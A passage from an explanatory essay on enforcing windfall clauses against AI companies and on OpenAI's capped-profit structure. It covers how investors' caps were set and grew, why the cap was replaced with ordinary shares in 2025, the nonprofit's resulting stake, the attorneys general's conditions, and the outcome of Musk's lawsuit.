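L < (1 − q) × C

| Chance of enforcement | Expected payment after a breach | Other costs needed to deter a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $122 billion | $366 billion |
| 50% | $244 billion | $244 billion |
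| 90% | $439 billion | $49 billion |
| 99% | $483 billion | $4.9 billion |

Even a 99% chance of enforcement isn't enough to deter a company from breaking the promise if the other costs of doing so are small. Delay also helps the company. If it can earn 10% a year on its money, paying the full $488 billion five years late without interest costs it only $303 billion in today's money. The contract should therefore charge interest on late payments at a commercial rate.

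The drafters can't double the bill for a company that refuses to pay, because English courts strike down penalties that are out of all proportion to the injured side's legitimate interest, and American courts apply a similar rule. Most of the deterrence would have to come from damage to the company's reputation. A company that openly refused to pay $488 billion would lose the goodwill it gained by signing and give politicians a strong reason to tax it, which could easily cost it more than it saved. But a company that sold its technology early and denied knowing its value would face much less political backlash, so companies would be most tempted by the breaches that are hardest to prove.

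Shareholders might push the directors to break the promise. If the company's own lawyers estimate a 50% chance of winning the dispute, paying immediately looks like giving up $244 billion. The directors of a public benefit corporation would find it easier to justify paying anyway.

### Can better drafting fix this?

The most promising fix is for the company to pledge shares instead of cash. English courts consider shares in private companies unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over. A listed company would need to create a special class of shares that the distributor couldn't buy on the market.

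Owning shares in the signatory would also protect the distributor if the signatory sold a business unit for shares in the buyer. A distributor that already owned 10% of the signatory would receive 10% of the buyer's shares distributed to shareholders. The directors would also owe it the same duties as other shareholders.

But the distributor must own the shares before the sale. If it receives them only once the company earns a windfall, the company can sell the technology first. The convertible bonds that O'Keefe and his coauthors propose have the same weakness. Issuing the shares at the start avoids this, but it takes something from the existing shareholders immediately, which makes the clause much less appealing to companies. The contract would also have to limit later share issues, because a company could sell enough preferred shares to leave the distributor's shares nearly worthless.

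**Expert valuation.** The contract could require a panel of experts in AI, economics and law to decide how much a breach had cost the distributor. English courts rarely overturn such decisions, so the distributor would not have to persuade a sceptical judge. But the company would try to appoint experts who doubted that a windfall was likely, and even well-chosen experts disagree widely about AI progress.

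The company would also know more than the panel. If it privately estimated an 80% chance of owing $488 billion, its expected bill would be $390 billion. A panel that put the chance at 10% would award only $49 billion, and the company would gain by breaking the contract. Regular access to the company's confidential information would help the panel, but few companies would agree to that. A panel of experts is still probably better than leaving the estimate to a judge, especially if the panel can wait a few years to see what the technology earns.

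Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is a realistic possibility and not speculative, which might prevent the company from arguing the opposite in court. English courts have mostly applied this principle, called contractual estoppel, to clauses in which one side agrees that it did not rely on the other's statements. A judge might treat the declaration as a disguised penalty, because it could make the company liable for billions when the distributor would probably have received nothing.

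The declaration could also weaken the directors' best defence in Delaware, which is that a windfall was unlikely when they signed. The contract could state an estimated probability rather than call the windfall realistic, since a 5% chance can be both unlikely and a real possibility.

A real promise from the distributor helps make the contract binding. It also makes specific performance, a court order to carry out the contract, possible in principle. It doesn't make such an order likely, because a judge could still decide that damages were enough. A clause naming specific performance as the main remedy might influence a judge or discourage a breach, but English courts don't let contracts take away their discretion.

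None of these repairs fully protects the distributor from an innocent buyer, so it would be better to prevent the sale. The contract could forbid the company to sell or exclusively license important AI technology unless the buyer also accepted the clause. If the company published this rule, buyers would find it hard to claim they had acted in good faith. Publishing it could increase the risk under British competition law, but is probably still the better choice because a secret sale seems the greater danger to the clause.

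### A company stronger than the courts

Every repair works only if the company obeys a court that rules against it. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with large obligations under the clause would, by definition, be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses, lawmakers or the police, or use its own AI to outmatch the distributor's lawyers.

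Proposed safeguards include choosing courts with wide jurisdiction and a good record of enforcing their decisions, giving the distributor shares in the company, and making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The distributor could also have a right to use any AI that might give the company an advantage in litigation. These measures would help against a company that fights hard in court but accepts the result, though they would do little against one that ignores the courts. Shares are a legal right that also depends on courts to enforce it, and a company that refused to pay could also refuse access to its AI.

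O'Keefe and his coauthors accept that the clause can't solve this problem, which would also affect taxes and every other legal claim on the company. But a government, unlike a charity, can send police, freeze bank accounts or cut off a data centre's electricity. So the clause would depend on the government of the country where the company keeps its money and computers.

That government might not want to help, because the clause would send much of the money abroad, whereas a national tax would keep most of it at home. A company could offer the government part of what it owed the distributor, and the company and the government would both be better off if the courts then found a reason not to enforce the contract. The distributor's best protection against such a deal would be support from that country's voters, who would be more likely to object if they expected to receive some of the money.

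## How did OpenAI's profit cap work?

OpenAI's investors agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The nonprofit therefore did not have to collect the excess from a reluctant payer. Under a windfall clause, by contrast, the company first earns a fortune and then has to pay out part of it.

### Why a nonprofit took investors

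Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 to benefit everyone by developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Its articles of incorporation ruled out private gain, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of exhibits from Musk's later lawsuit against the company.

OpenAI initially relied on donations, which made up most of its roughly $33 million in revenue in 2017. It had 99 employees that year, and its founders worried that a single data centre might cost $100 million. In December 2018, Musk, who had left the board that February, told Altman that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to compete with Google and that OpenAI needed billions a year. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shares to sell, so it could not offer investors a return.

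In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary called OpenAI LP. It wanted to raise billions of dollars for computing power and to offer its staff something like shares in a startup. It found no existing legal structure that allowed this while protecting its mission, so it designed one and called it a "capped-profit" company. Altman defended the decision in a 2022 text message to Musk, writing that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital and still "give the AGI to humanity".

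### Who was in control

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran it as the general partner, and investors and employees shared in the returns as limited partners. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay the limited partners.

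In an August 2018 term sheet, OpenAI warned prospective investors that they could lose everything and advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their fiduciary duties only to the nonprofit, and OpenAI was free to spend all its cash on research. Musk's financial adviser, Jared Birchall, nonetheless called the arrangement a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure".

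OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) kept this freedom to reinvest. The agreement governed a company whose members included OpenAI employees. By default, members earned a quarter of their stake after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years.

The nonprofit therefore had no guaranteed income either. While the company reinvested its profits, nobody received anything, however profitable it became.

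### The order of payment

The cap applied to each investor's total return over all years. Suppose OpenAI had only one investor, who put in $10 million in the first round, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, or $1 billion. If OpenAI paid out $600 million a year, the investor would receive all of it in the first year and $400 million in the second. The nonprofit would receive the other $200 million in the second year and everything after that.

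Now suppose a second investor puts in $1 billion, with returns capped at six times that amount, or $6 billion. For simplicity, assume the first investor is paid in full before the second gets anything.

| Total paid out | First investor | Second investor | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $4 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | $0 |
| $7 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion | $0 |
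| $10 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $6 billion | $93 billion |

The nonprofit receives nothing until payouts exceed $7 billion. Paying the second investor first would change who waits longer, but not that total. In general, if each investor i puts in a sum I with a cap of m times, the residual begins when total payouts reach:

threshold = I₁ × m₁ + I₂ × m₂ + I₃ × m₃ + …

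OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to give later investors lower multiples. A lower multiple benefits the nonprofit by reducing the maximum return on each dollar invested, but a company that raises far more money can still raise the threshold. In the example, the second investor's multiple is much lower than the first's, yet the second investment raises the threshold from $1 billion to $7 billion.

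### What OpenAI promised later investors

OpenAI negotiated later caps separately with each investor and did not announce them. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, so the published cap of 100 times the investment did not apply to it. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collected the public evidence, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It suggests calling OpenAI a company that tends to negotiate profit caps rather than a "capped-profit company".

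Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026 and produced much better evidence. Court documents gave holders a "target redemption amount", which was in effect their cap in dollars. The University of Michigan had invested $20 million and had a target of $2 billion, exactly 100 times as much, as The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* reported. The article describes the stake as now worth $2 billion, but the target was a limit on what the university could receive, not an estimate of its market value. The same exhibit listed four other early investors:

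- Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, with $50 million;
- the foundation of Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also with $50 million;
- a fund of the startup incubator Y Combinator, with $10 million;
- the trust of the software engineer Paul Buchheit, with $3 million.

Microsoft invested much more, putting in $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, about seven times the $13 billion it invested. That multiple fits Altman's remark. When Musk's lawyer called the terms "not bad", Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the return could also have been zero or negative.

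The nonprofit also had a target. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained the figures when he testified for Musk, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion to meet every holder's target. Of that, $6.08 billion was for the nonprofit, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million, also a multiple of 100.

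These figures show how the nonprofit's share would have changed as payouts grew, leaving out any later investors and any increase in the targets.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's own target | Residual | Nonprofit's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $275 billion | $6 billion | $0 | 2% |
| $300 billion | $6 billion | $25 billion | 10% |
| $538 billion | $6 billion | $263 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $6 billion | $725 billion | 73% |
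| $5 trillion | $6 billion | $4.7 trillion | 95% |

Schizer objected that Microsoft would receive about 15 times as much as the nonprofit whose work had made the company possible. That is true of the first $275 billion, but the nonprofit would receive everything after that. OpenAI would have had difficulty paying out that much. NVIDIA returned $41.1 billion to its shareholders in its last full fiscal year, and at that rate OpenAI would have needed nearly seven years to reach $275 billion.

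The evidence for the order in which investors would have been paid comes from press reports. Michigan ranked ahead of Microsoft, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026). The technology commentator M.G. Siegler wrote that Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its investment and 49% after that. If those percentages applied until Microsoft had received $92 billion, OpenAI would have distributed about $179 billion in profit by then, including $87 billion to other holders.

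### A cap that grew by 20% a year

In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared. The trial confirmed the increase for Microsoft, whose January 2023 board memo described annual increases of 20% from 2025, plus adjustments for inflation, until Microsoft reached its target. Schizer testified that the increases for investors would come out of the nonprofit's residual.

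Growth at that rate doubles a target in less than four years. If all the targets had grown by 20% a year and OpenAI had paid nothing out in the meantime, the $275 billion threshold would have risen to:

- $684 billion after five years;
- $1.7 trillion after ten years;
- $10.5 trillion after twenty years.

On these terms, investors were more like lenders charging 20% interest than shareholders with a fixed limit on their returns. The 20% annual increase also made reinvestment risky for the nonprofit. Suppose OpenAI had $300 billion available to pay out and owed $275 billion, leaving $25 billion for the nonprofit. If it waited a year, it would owe $330 billion, and nothing would be left for the nonprofit unless the money available had grown by more than 10%.

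The increases had little time to accumulate, because OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock in October 2025.

### How the cap differed from a windfall clause

| | Windfall clause | OpenAI's profit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A year's profit exceeds a set share of GWP | Total payouts exceed the sum of all the holders' targets |
| Marginal rate | 1%, 20% or 50%, in the sketched function | 0% before the threshold and 100% after it |
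| Duration | Starts afresh each year | Permanent once the company meets every target |
| Beneficiary | A distributor outside the company | The nonprofit that controls the company |

The different triggers matter most for a company that is very profitable but not enormous by world standards. A company that earned $100 billion a year and paid it all out would never owe anything under the sketched windfall function, because payments start at about $126 billion in annual profit in the 2026 economy. Under a cap with a fixed threshold of $275 billion, the nonprofit would start to receive a residual in the third year and would have $731 billion by the end of the tenth.

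A company that earned 2% of GWP, or $2.53 trillion, would owe $264 billion under the clause even if it reinvested the rest. Under the cap, the nonprofit would receive nothing if the company reinvested all its profits. If the company distributed them all, the nonprofit would receive about $2.26 trillion in the first year and the full amount in every later year. The cap could therefore raise far more than the clause, but only if the company distributed its profits.

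Like Bostrom's original proposal, OpenAI's cap weakened the incentive to earn more, because its marginal rate was 100%. The problem was smaller at OpenAI because the nonprofit controlled the company and would gain from every additional dollar. But investors and employees who had reached their caps would gain nothing more, so the company might have needed to offer them new stakes to keep them interested, which would have raised the threshold again.

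Any later fundraising would also have raised the threshold. Under a windfall clause, new shareholders bear part of the cost unless the contract exempts them. New investors in OpenAI instead received claims that ranked ahead of the residual. Only the nonprofit's board could keep the threshold from rising indefinitely, and it also wanted the company to have enough money to build AGI.

The cap was simple to administer because its beneficiary, OpenAI's nonprofit, controlled the company and did not need to audit it. But the nonprofit was also responsible for the company's success, so it would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether to enforce the cap, while an independent distributor could refuse to change the contract. OpenAI said from the beginning that it might update the structure "as the world changes".

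### Was 100 times too high to matter?

Many people in 2019 thought the cap was a weak limit. Vice's *OpenAI’s Mission to Benefit Humanity Now Includes Seeking Profit* called the financial caps "extremely modest", and TechCrunch reported worries that OpenAI would become no different from other AI startups. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) compared a return of 100 times with what people earn by investing early in a startup that does extremely well. A limit that only the most successful investments reach would cost most investors nothing.

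OpenAI's later growth weakened this criticism. *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Khosla Ventures invested its $50 million when OpenAI was valued at $1 billion. In an ordinary company, that would buy a 5% stake, which would be worth 100 times as much when the company reached $100 billion, or somewhat later if new shares diluted it. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which would make a stake of only 0.6% worth more than Khosla's $5 billion limit. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI’s plans to retain nonprofit*, another forum post, had already concluded that the cap was "always too low" because first-round investors would reach it at a valuation of $300 billion.

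Both sides of this argument paid too much attention to the first funding round. Its five known investors put in $133 million, so a cap of 100 times would have limited their returns to $13.3 billion, about 5% of the $275 billion threshold. Cutting their multiple from 100 to 10 would have lowered the threshold by only $12 billion. Microsoft's multiple of seven mattered much more because it applied to a $13 billion investment.

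OpenAI defended the cap as meant for outcomes far beyond ordinary success. In 2019 it expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. Altman said that AGI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that people could ever reach, and that one group of investors should not have it all. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi argues that most of the money OpenAI might make lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion.

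Even an unlikely residual could be valuable. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of paying out $100 billion in total and a 10% chance of paying out $10 trillion, which makes the expected payout $1.09 trillion. With a threshold of $275 billion, the nonprofit would have a 90% chance of getting no residual, but its expected residual would be $973 billion, or 89% of the expected payout.

This is a good answer to the claim that the cap was too high only if the threshold stays fixed, but the threshold rises by 20% a year. If the $10 trillion arrived after twenty years of increases, with no earlier payouts, the threshold would be $10.5 trillion and the nonprofit would receive no residual.

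## Why was OpenAI's cap removed, and what replaced it?

OpenAI's profit cap lasted from March 2019 until October 28, 2025. On that day, investors, employees and the nonprofit exchanged their old claims on the company for ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. The nonprofit gave up its claim on everything above the caps in return for about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company becomes far more valuable. It also kept control, which OpenAI had at first planned to take away.

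### The plan of 2024 and the reversal of 2025

In autumn 2024, news spread that OpenAI wanted to free its business from its nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A state's attorney general is its chief legal officer and supervises its charities. Because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, Jennings represented the people it exists to help, "all of humanity". Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also investigated.

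OpenAI announced its plan in December 2024. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would no longer oversee it.

Elon Musk was already suing OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into it in its early years and accused Sam Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In February 2025, Musk offered to buy the nonprofit for $97.4 billion. In a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the offer as a competitor's attempt to disrupt the company's fundraising.

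Former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's case, calling the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" of the mission. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to stop the restructuring and have the nonprofit's assets properly valued and transferred to charities independent of OpenAI. An open letter called "Not for Private Gain", whose signatories included former employees and Nobel laureates, argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

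OpenAI changed its plan on May 5, 2025, so that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a large shareholder in the new public benefit corporation. OpenAI said it made the decision after talking to civic leaders and both attorneys general, while Jennings's office credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the April petition rested on misconceptions, because nobody was proposing to end the nonprofit's control. That was true by then, but the Delaware statement confirms that the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's control.

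The opponents had therefore won on control, the issue they had focused on. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would replace its capped stakes with ordinary stock.

### OpenAI's case for ordinary shares

OpenAI mainly argued that it could no longer raise enough money under the cap. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure. Jon Keegan reported for Sherwood News that OpenAI risked losing $20 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of 2025.

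OpenAI's competitors did not have this difficulty. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and Musk had raised more than $12 billion for his company xAI. OpenAI argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. The nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap would then be worth little.

Ordinary shares are also easier to use. *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal* (Levine, 2025) described a business in which employees, venture capitalists and Microsoft were entitled to different parts of the future profits. Anyone who was offered such a stake, as pay or in exchange for a startup, would have to work out where it ranked among the other claims and when it would stop earning. Altman said that ordinary stock would make it easier to raise capital and buy other companies (Fortune, 2025).

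Altman gave another reason in a letter to employees on the day of the reversal. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed that one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. If competition limits each company's profits, a cap meant to redistribute a monopolist's fortune serves little purpose.

Finally, the nonprofit would get its money sooner. It had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, and under the old terms it might have waited decades for a residual. OpenAI's board chair announced the exchange in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), saying it gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

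### The case against

If competition made it unlikely that any company would earn enough to reach the cap, as Altman argued, then the cap cost investors almost nothing and they had little reason to insist on removing it. If they did insist, they presumably thought OpenAI had a real chance of exceeding it. For any given amount of profit, whatever investors gain from removing the cap comes out of the nonprofit's share.

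The cap itself was probably as much of a problem as the confusing way OpenAI had set it. OpenAI could have created a simpler cap by issuing one class of shares that all expired after paying the same multiple. But those shares would still have sold for less than uncapped ones, which rivals were offering investors.

The cap was also meant to matter most if AGI created extreme wealth. With ordinary, uncapped shares, an investor who owned 10% of the company would receive 10% of that wealth. Directors would also face owners who gain from every additional dollar, whereas investors who had reached their caps would have had no financial reason to object if the company slowed down.

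Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought critics had won little even on control. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he called the May announcement a commitment to a status quo that had already failed, and accused OpenAI of rushing risky products to market. Speaking to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) after the exchange, he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a slight overstatement, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But it took him back within days, after nearly all the employees had sided with him.

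Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who led "Not for Private Gain", wanted to know whether the company's commercial goals would still be legally subordinate to its mission. In 2019, OpenAI had told investors that the mission came first and that it might never make a profit. Hedley's concern was justified because the directors of a public benefit corporation must also weigh shareholders' interests. The attorneys general later addressed part of that concern.

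OpenAI and its critics both had a reasonable case. OpenAI's case depends on how much more the company could earn with ordinary shares, while the critics' case depends on how much the nonprofit's claim to profits above the cap was worth.

### What each holder received

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion at the time of the exchange. The table compares what each group was due under the 2023 agreement with what it held after the exchange.

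| Holder | Target under the 2023 agreement | Stake after the exchange | Value at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation | $6 billion, plus the residual | About 26%, plus a warrant | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | $92 billion | About 27% | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | $177 billion | About 47% | $235 billion |

The last group includes people who invested after 2023, so its two figures don't cover quite the same holders. The targets were limits on future payments, while the values on the right are what investors thought the shares were worth that day. Even so, Microsoft's stake was already worth $43 billion more than its original target, and there is no longer a cap on its growth.

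Microsoft held 32.5% of OpenAI before recent funding rounds, according to OpenAI (2025). In the restructuring negotiations, Microsoft secured rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. It gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The deal also lifted a restriction on raising capital that dated from the companies' 2019 partnership, according to *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025).

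The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The price would have to grow by about 16.6% a year. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion.

OpenAI says that the Foundation would get "significant additional equity", and more of it the further the price exceeds the target, but gives no number of shares. Warrants of this kind often pay the holder the difference between the market price and the set price, in shares. If this one does, and it covers N shares, the Foundation would receive:

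new shares = N × (market price − set price) ÷ market price

It would receive about 9% of N at 11 times the 2025 price, and half of N at 20 times. The description also suggests that only the price at the end of the 15 years counts. If OpenAI's shares rose to 20 times their 2025 price by 2035 but fell to nine times that price by 2040, the warrant would pay nothing.

The Foundation's interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This included $140.2 billion in ordinary equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The interests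 have probably grown in value since. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 26% stake would be worth about $222 billion, although shares sold to new investors will have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

Let V be everything that OpenAI will ever pay its owners, and let C be the total of all the capped claims. Under the cap, the nonprofit's residual was V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Its new stake brings in 0.26 × V. The residual was therefore worth more if:

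V − C > 0.26 × V

which is the same as:

V > C ÷ 0.74

Under the 2023 agreement, C was $275 billion, so the old terms were better for the nonprofit if OpenAI paid out more than about $372 billion. If every target had grown by 20% a year for ten years before OpenAI paid anything, C would have reached $1.7 trillion and the break-even point $2.3 trillion.

| Total paid out (V) | 26% stake | Residual if C is $275 billion | Residual if C is $1.7 trillion |
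|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $65 billion | $0 | $0 |
| $500 billion | $130 billion | $225 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $260 billion | $725 billion | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $3.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of the money it would have received in the best outcomes in exchange for a substantial sum in the ordinary ones. In a $10 trillion outcome, the warrant would have to add 57 to 71 percentage points to the nonprofit's stake to make up for the loss.

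Nobody knew in 2025 which row would apply, so a fair price would have to average over all of them. Suppose OpenAI had an 80% chance of paying out $200 billion and a 20% chance of paying out $1.7 trillion, for an average of $500 billion. On average, the stake would be worth $130 billion, while the residual would be worth $285 billion if C stayed at $275 billion and nothing if C had grown to $1.7 trillion. So whether the exchange was fair depends heavily on how fast the capped claims were growing.

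The targets may have been growing faster than OpenAI could have paid them. If they all rose by 20% a year, as Microsoft's did, the total would have increased by $55 billion in the first year. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, and it had large costs to cover from that. On those terms, the residual was already getting further from being paid before it was removed, which makes the exchange look better for the nonprofit. The 20% increase may therefore have been the most damaging concession.

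This calculation leaves out several things:

- It ignores the nonprofit's own $6 billion target, which would lower the first break-even point by about $8 billion.
- It leaves out the warrant, which pays only in the outcomes where the residual would have been largest.
- It holds C and the 26% fixed, although new investors would have raised the first under the cap and will dilute the second now.
- It ignores timing. The Foundation can sell shares long before OpenAI pays a dividend, but could not have spent a residual that didn't yet exist.

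The most important simplification is the assumption that V is the same under both structures, which OpenAI would dispute. If the company would have paid out V₀ under the cap, ordinary shares leave the nonprofit better off only if they raise the total above (V₀ − C) ÷ 0.26. With C at $275 billion and V₀ at $400 billion, the new total must exceed $481 billion, about a fifth more than V₀. This is plausible if the cap was driving investors away. With V₀ at $1 trillion, the new total must exceed about $2.8 trillion. OpenAI's fundraising argument is therefore strong if the company was heading for moderate success, but much weaker if it was already heading for a windfall.

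Most published estimates of the loss measure something else. In October 2024, Weissman estimated the nonprofit's control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company, at $30 billion or more, as The Markup (2025) reported, but the nonprofit kept that power. Musk bid $97.4 billion for the whole nonprofit, and the 26% stake was worth a third more than that on the day of the exchange. Zvi's charge of theft concerns outcomes like those in the last rows of the table, and it is much weaker if the capped claims were growing by 20% a year.

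### What the attorneys general can enforce

Both attorneys general imposed conditions on the exchange rather than going to court to stop it. Jennings said she had aimed to put safety ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control and make sure it was treated fairly. She hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the transaction.

Under the Delaware conditions:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
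- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation access to its research, technology and staff.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not serve on the company's board.

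The second condition answers part of Hedley's question. The mission comes before profit on safety, as it did in 2019, but the directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' interests on everything else, including pricing and fundraising.

On October 27, Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a contract containing California's terms, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Foundation's power comes from a special class of shares called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell the business. OpenAI must also meet regularly with Bonta's office and publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission.

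If OpenAI breaks the agreement, the attorney general can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change to the mission or a reduction of its Class N rights, and it must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to review the proposal. The notice requirement doesn't let the attorney general veto a proposal, but an attorney general who objected would have three weeks to prepare a lawsuit under California's general law on charities.

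The agreement also lets the Foundation's board give up the Class N shares without anyone's permission, although doing so would trigger the notice requirement. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported similar doubts among experts and advocates about how firmly the deal would hold.

Both documents protect the Foundation's control in much more detail than its money. Neither sets a minimum for its financial stake, so OpenAI can keep diluting it by selling shares to others. Neither requires the Foundation to give away a particular amount or mentions the residual. When Bonta agreed not to object, he relied partly on OpenAI's own statement that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit. If OpenAI left out important facts, he is no longer bound by that agreement, but unwinding the exchange would be very difficult once investors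 had bought and sold the new shares.

### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. It was the best chance for a court to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public, but the court never reached that question because a nine-person jury found on May 18, after two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Fortune (2026), she said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

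OpenAI had argued that any harm to Musk occurred before the cutoff dates for his three claims, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to The American Bazaar. The verdict form covered only these time limits. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal, as described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle because the jury's decision was a finding of fact, which appeal courts seldom overturn.

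Time limits on lawsuits would help protect a windfall clause from shareholders, but here they helped OpenAI. A donor who suspects that a charity is moving away from its purpose has to sue within a few years of the first steps in that direction, when there may be little money at stake and little evidence of harm.

Musk was also poorly placed to enforce the promise. In April 2025, Bonta's office had refused him relator status, which would have let him sue on the public's behalf. That left enforcement to the two attorneys general, and both had agreed not to object.

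### Share sales since the exchange

The verdict removed an obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. The company filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but has not chosen a date (Scripps News, *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company*, 2026). Inside Philanthropy (2026) notes that it is unusual for a charity to steer a company through such a sale.

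A listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control, which depends on the Class N shares, not the size of its stake. But the Foundation's stake would shrink if OpenAI issued new shares. Microsoft's stake fell from 32.5% to 27% in earlier rounds, and a similar dilution would take the Foundation from 26% to about 21.6%. OpenAI has also discussed giving the American government 5% of the company, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026). Issuing new shares for this would reduce a 26% stake to 24.7%.

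Dilution isn't necessarily a loss, because a smaller stake in a better-funded company may be worth more. A listing would also make it easier for the Foundation to sell shares and spend the money. But each sale would reduce its claim on any later windfall, a trade-off it didn't face with the old residual claim.

### Who bargained for the nonprofit?

Some investors who wanted the cap removed refused to invest. The nonprofit could have refused to give up the residual, but its directors were also responsible for the company that needed the money. After the exchange, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, the company's chief executive, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the Foundation's directors, who approved the terms unanimously.

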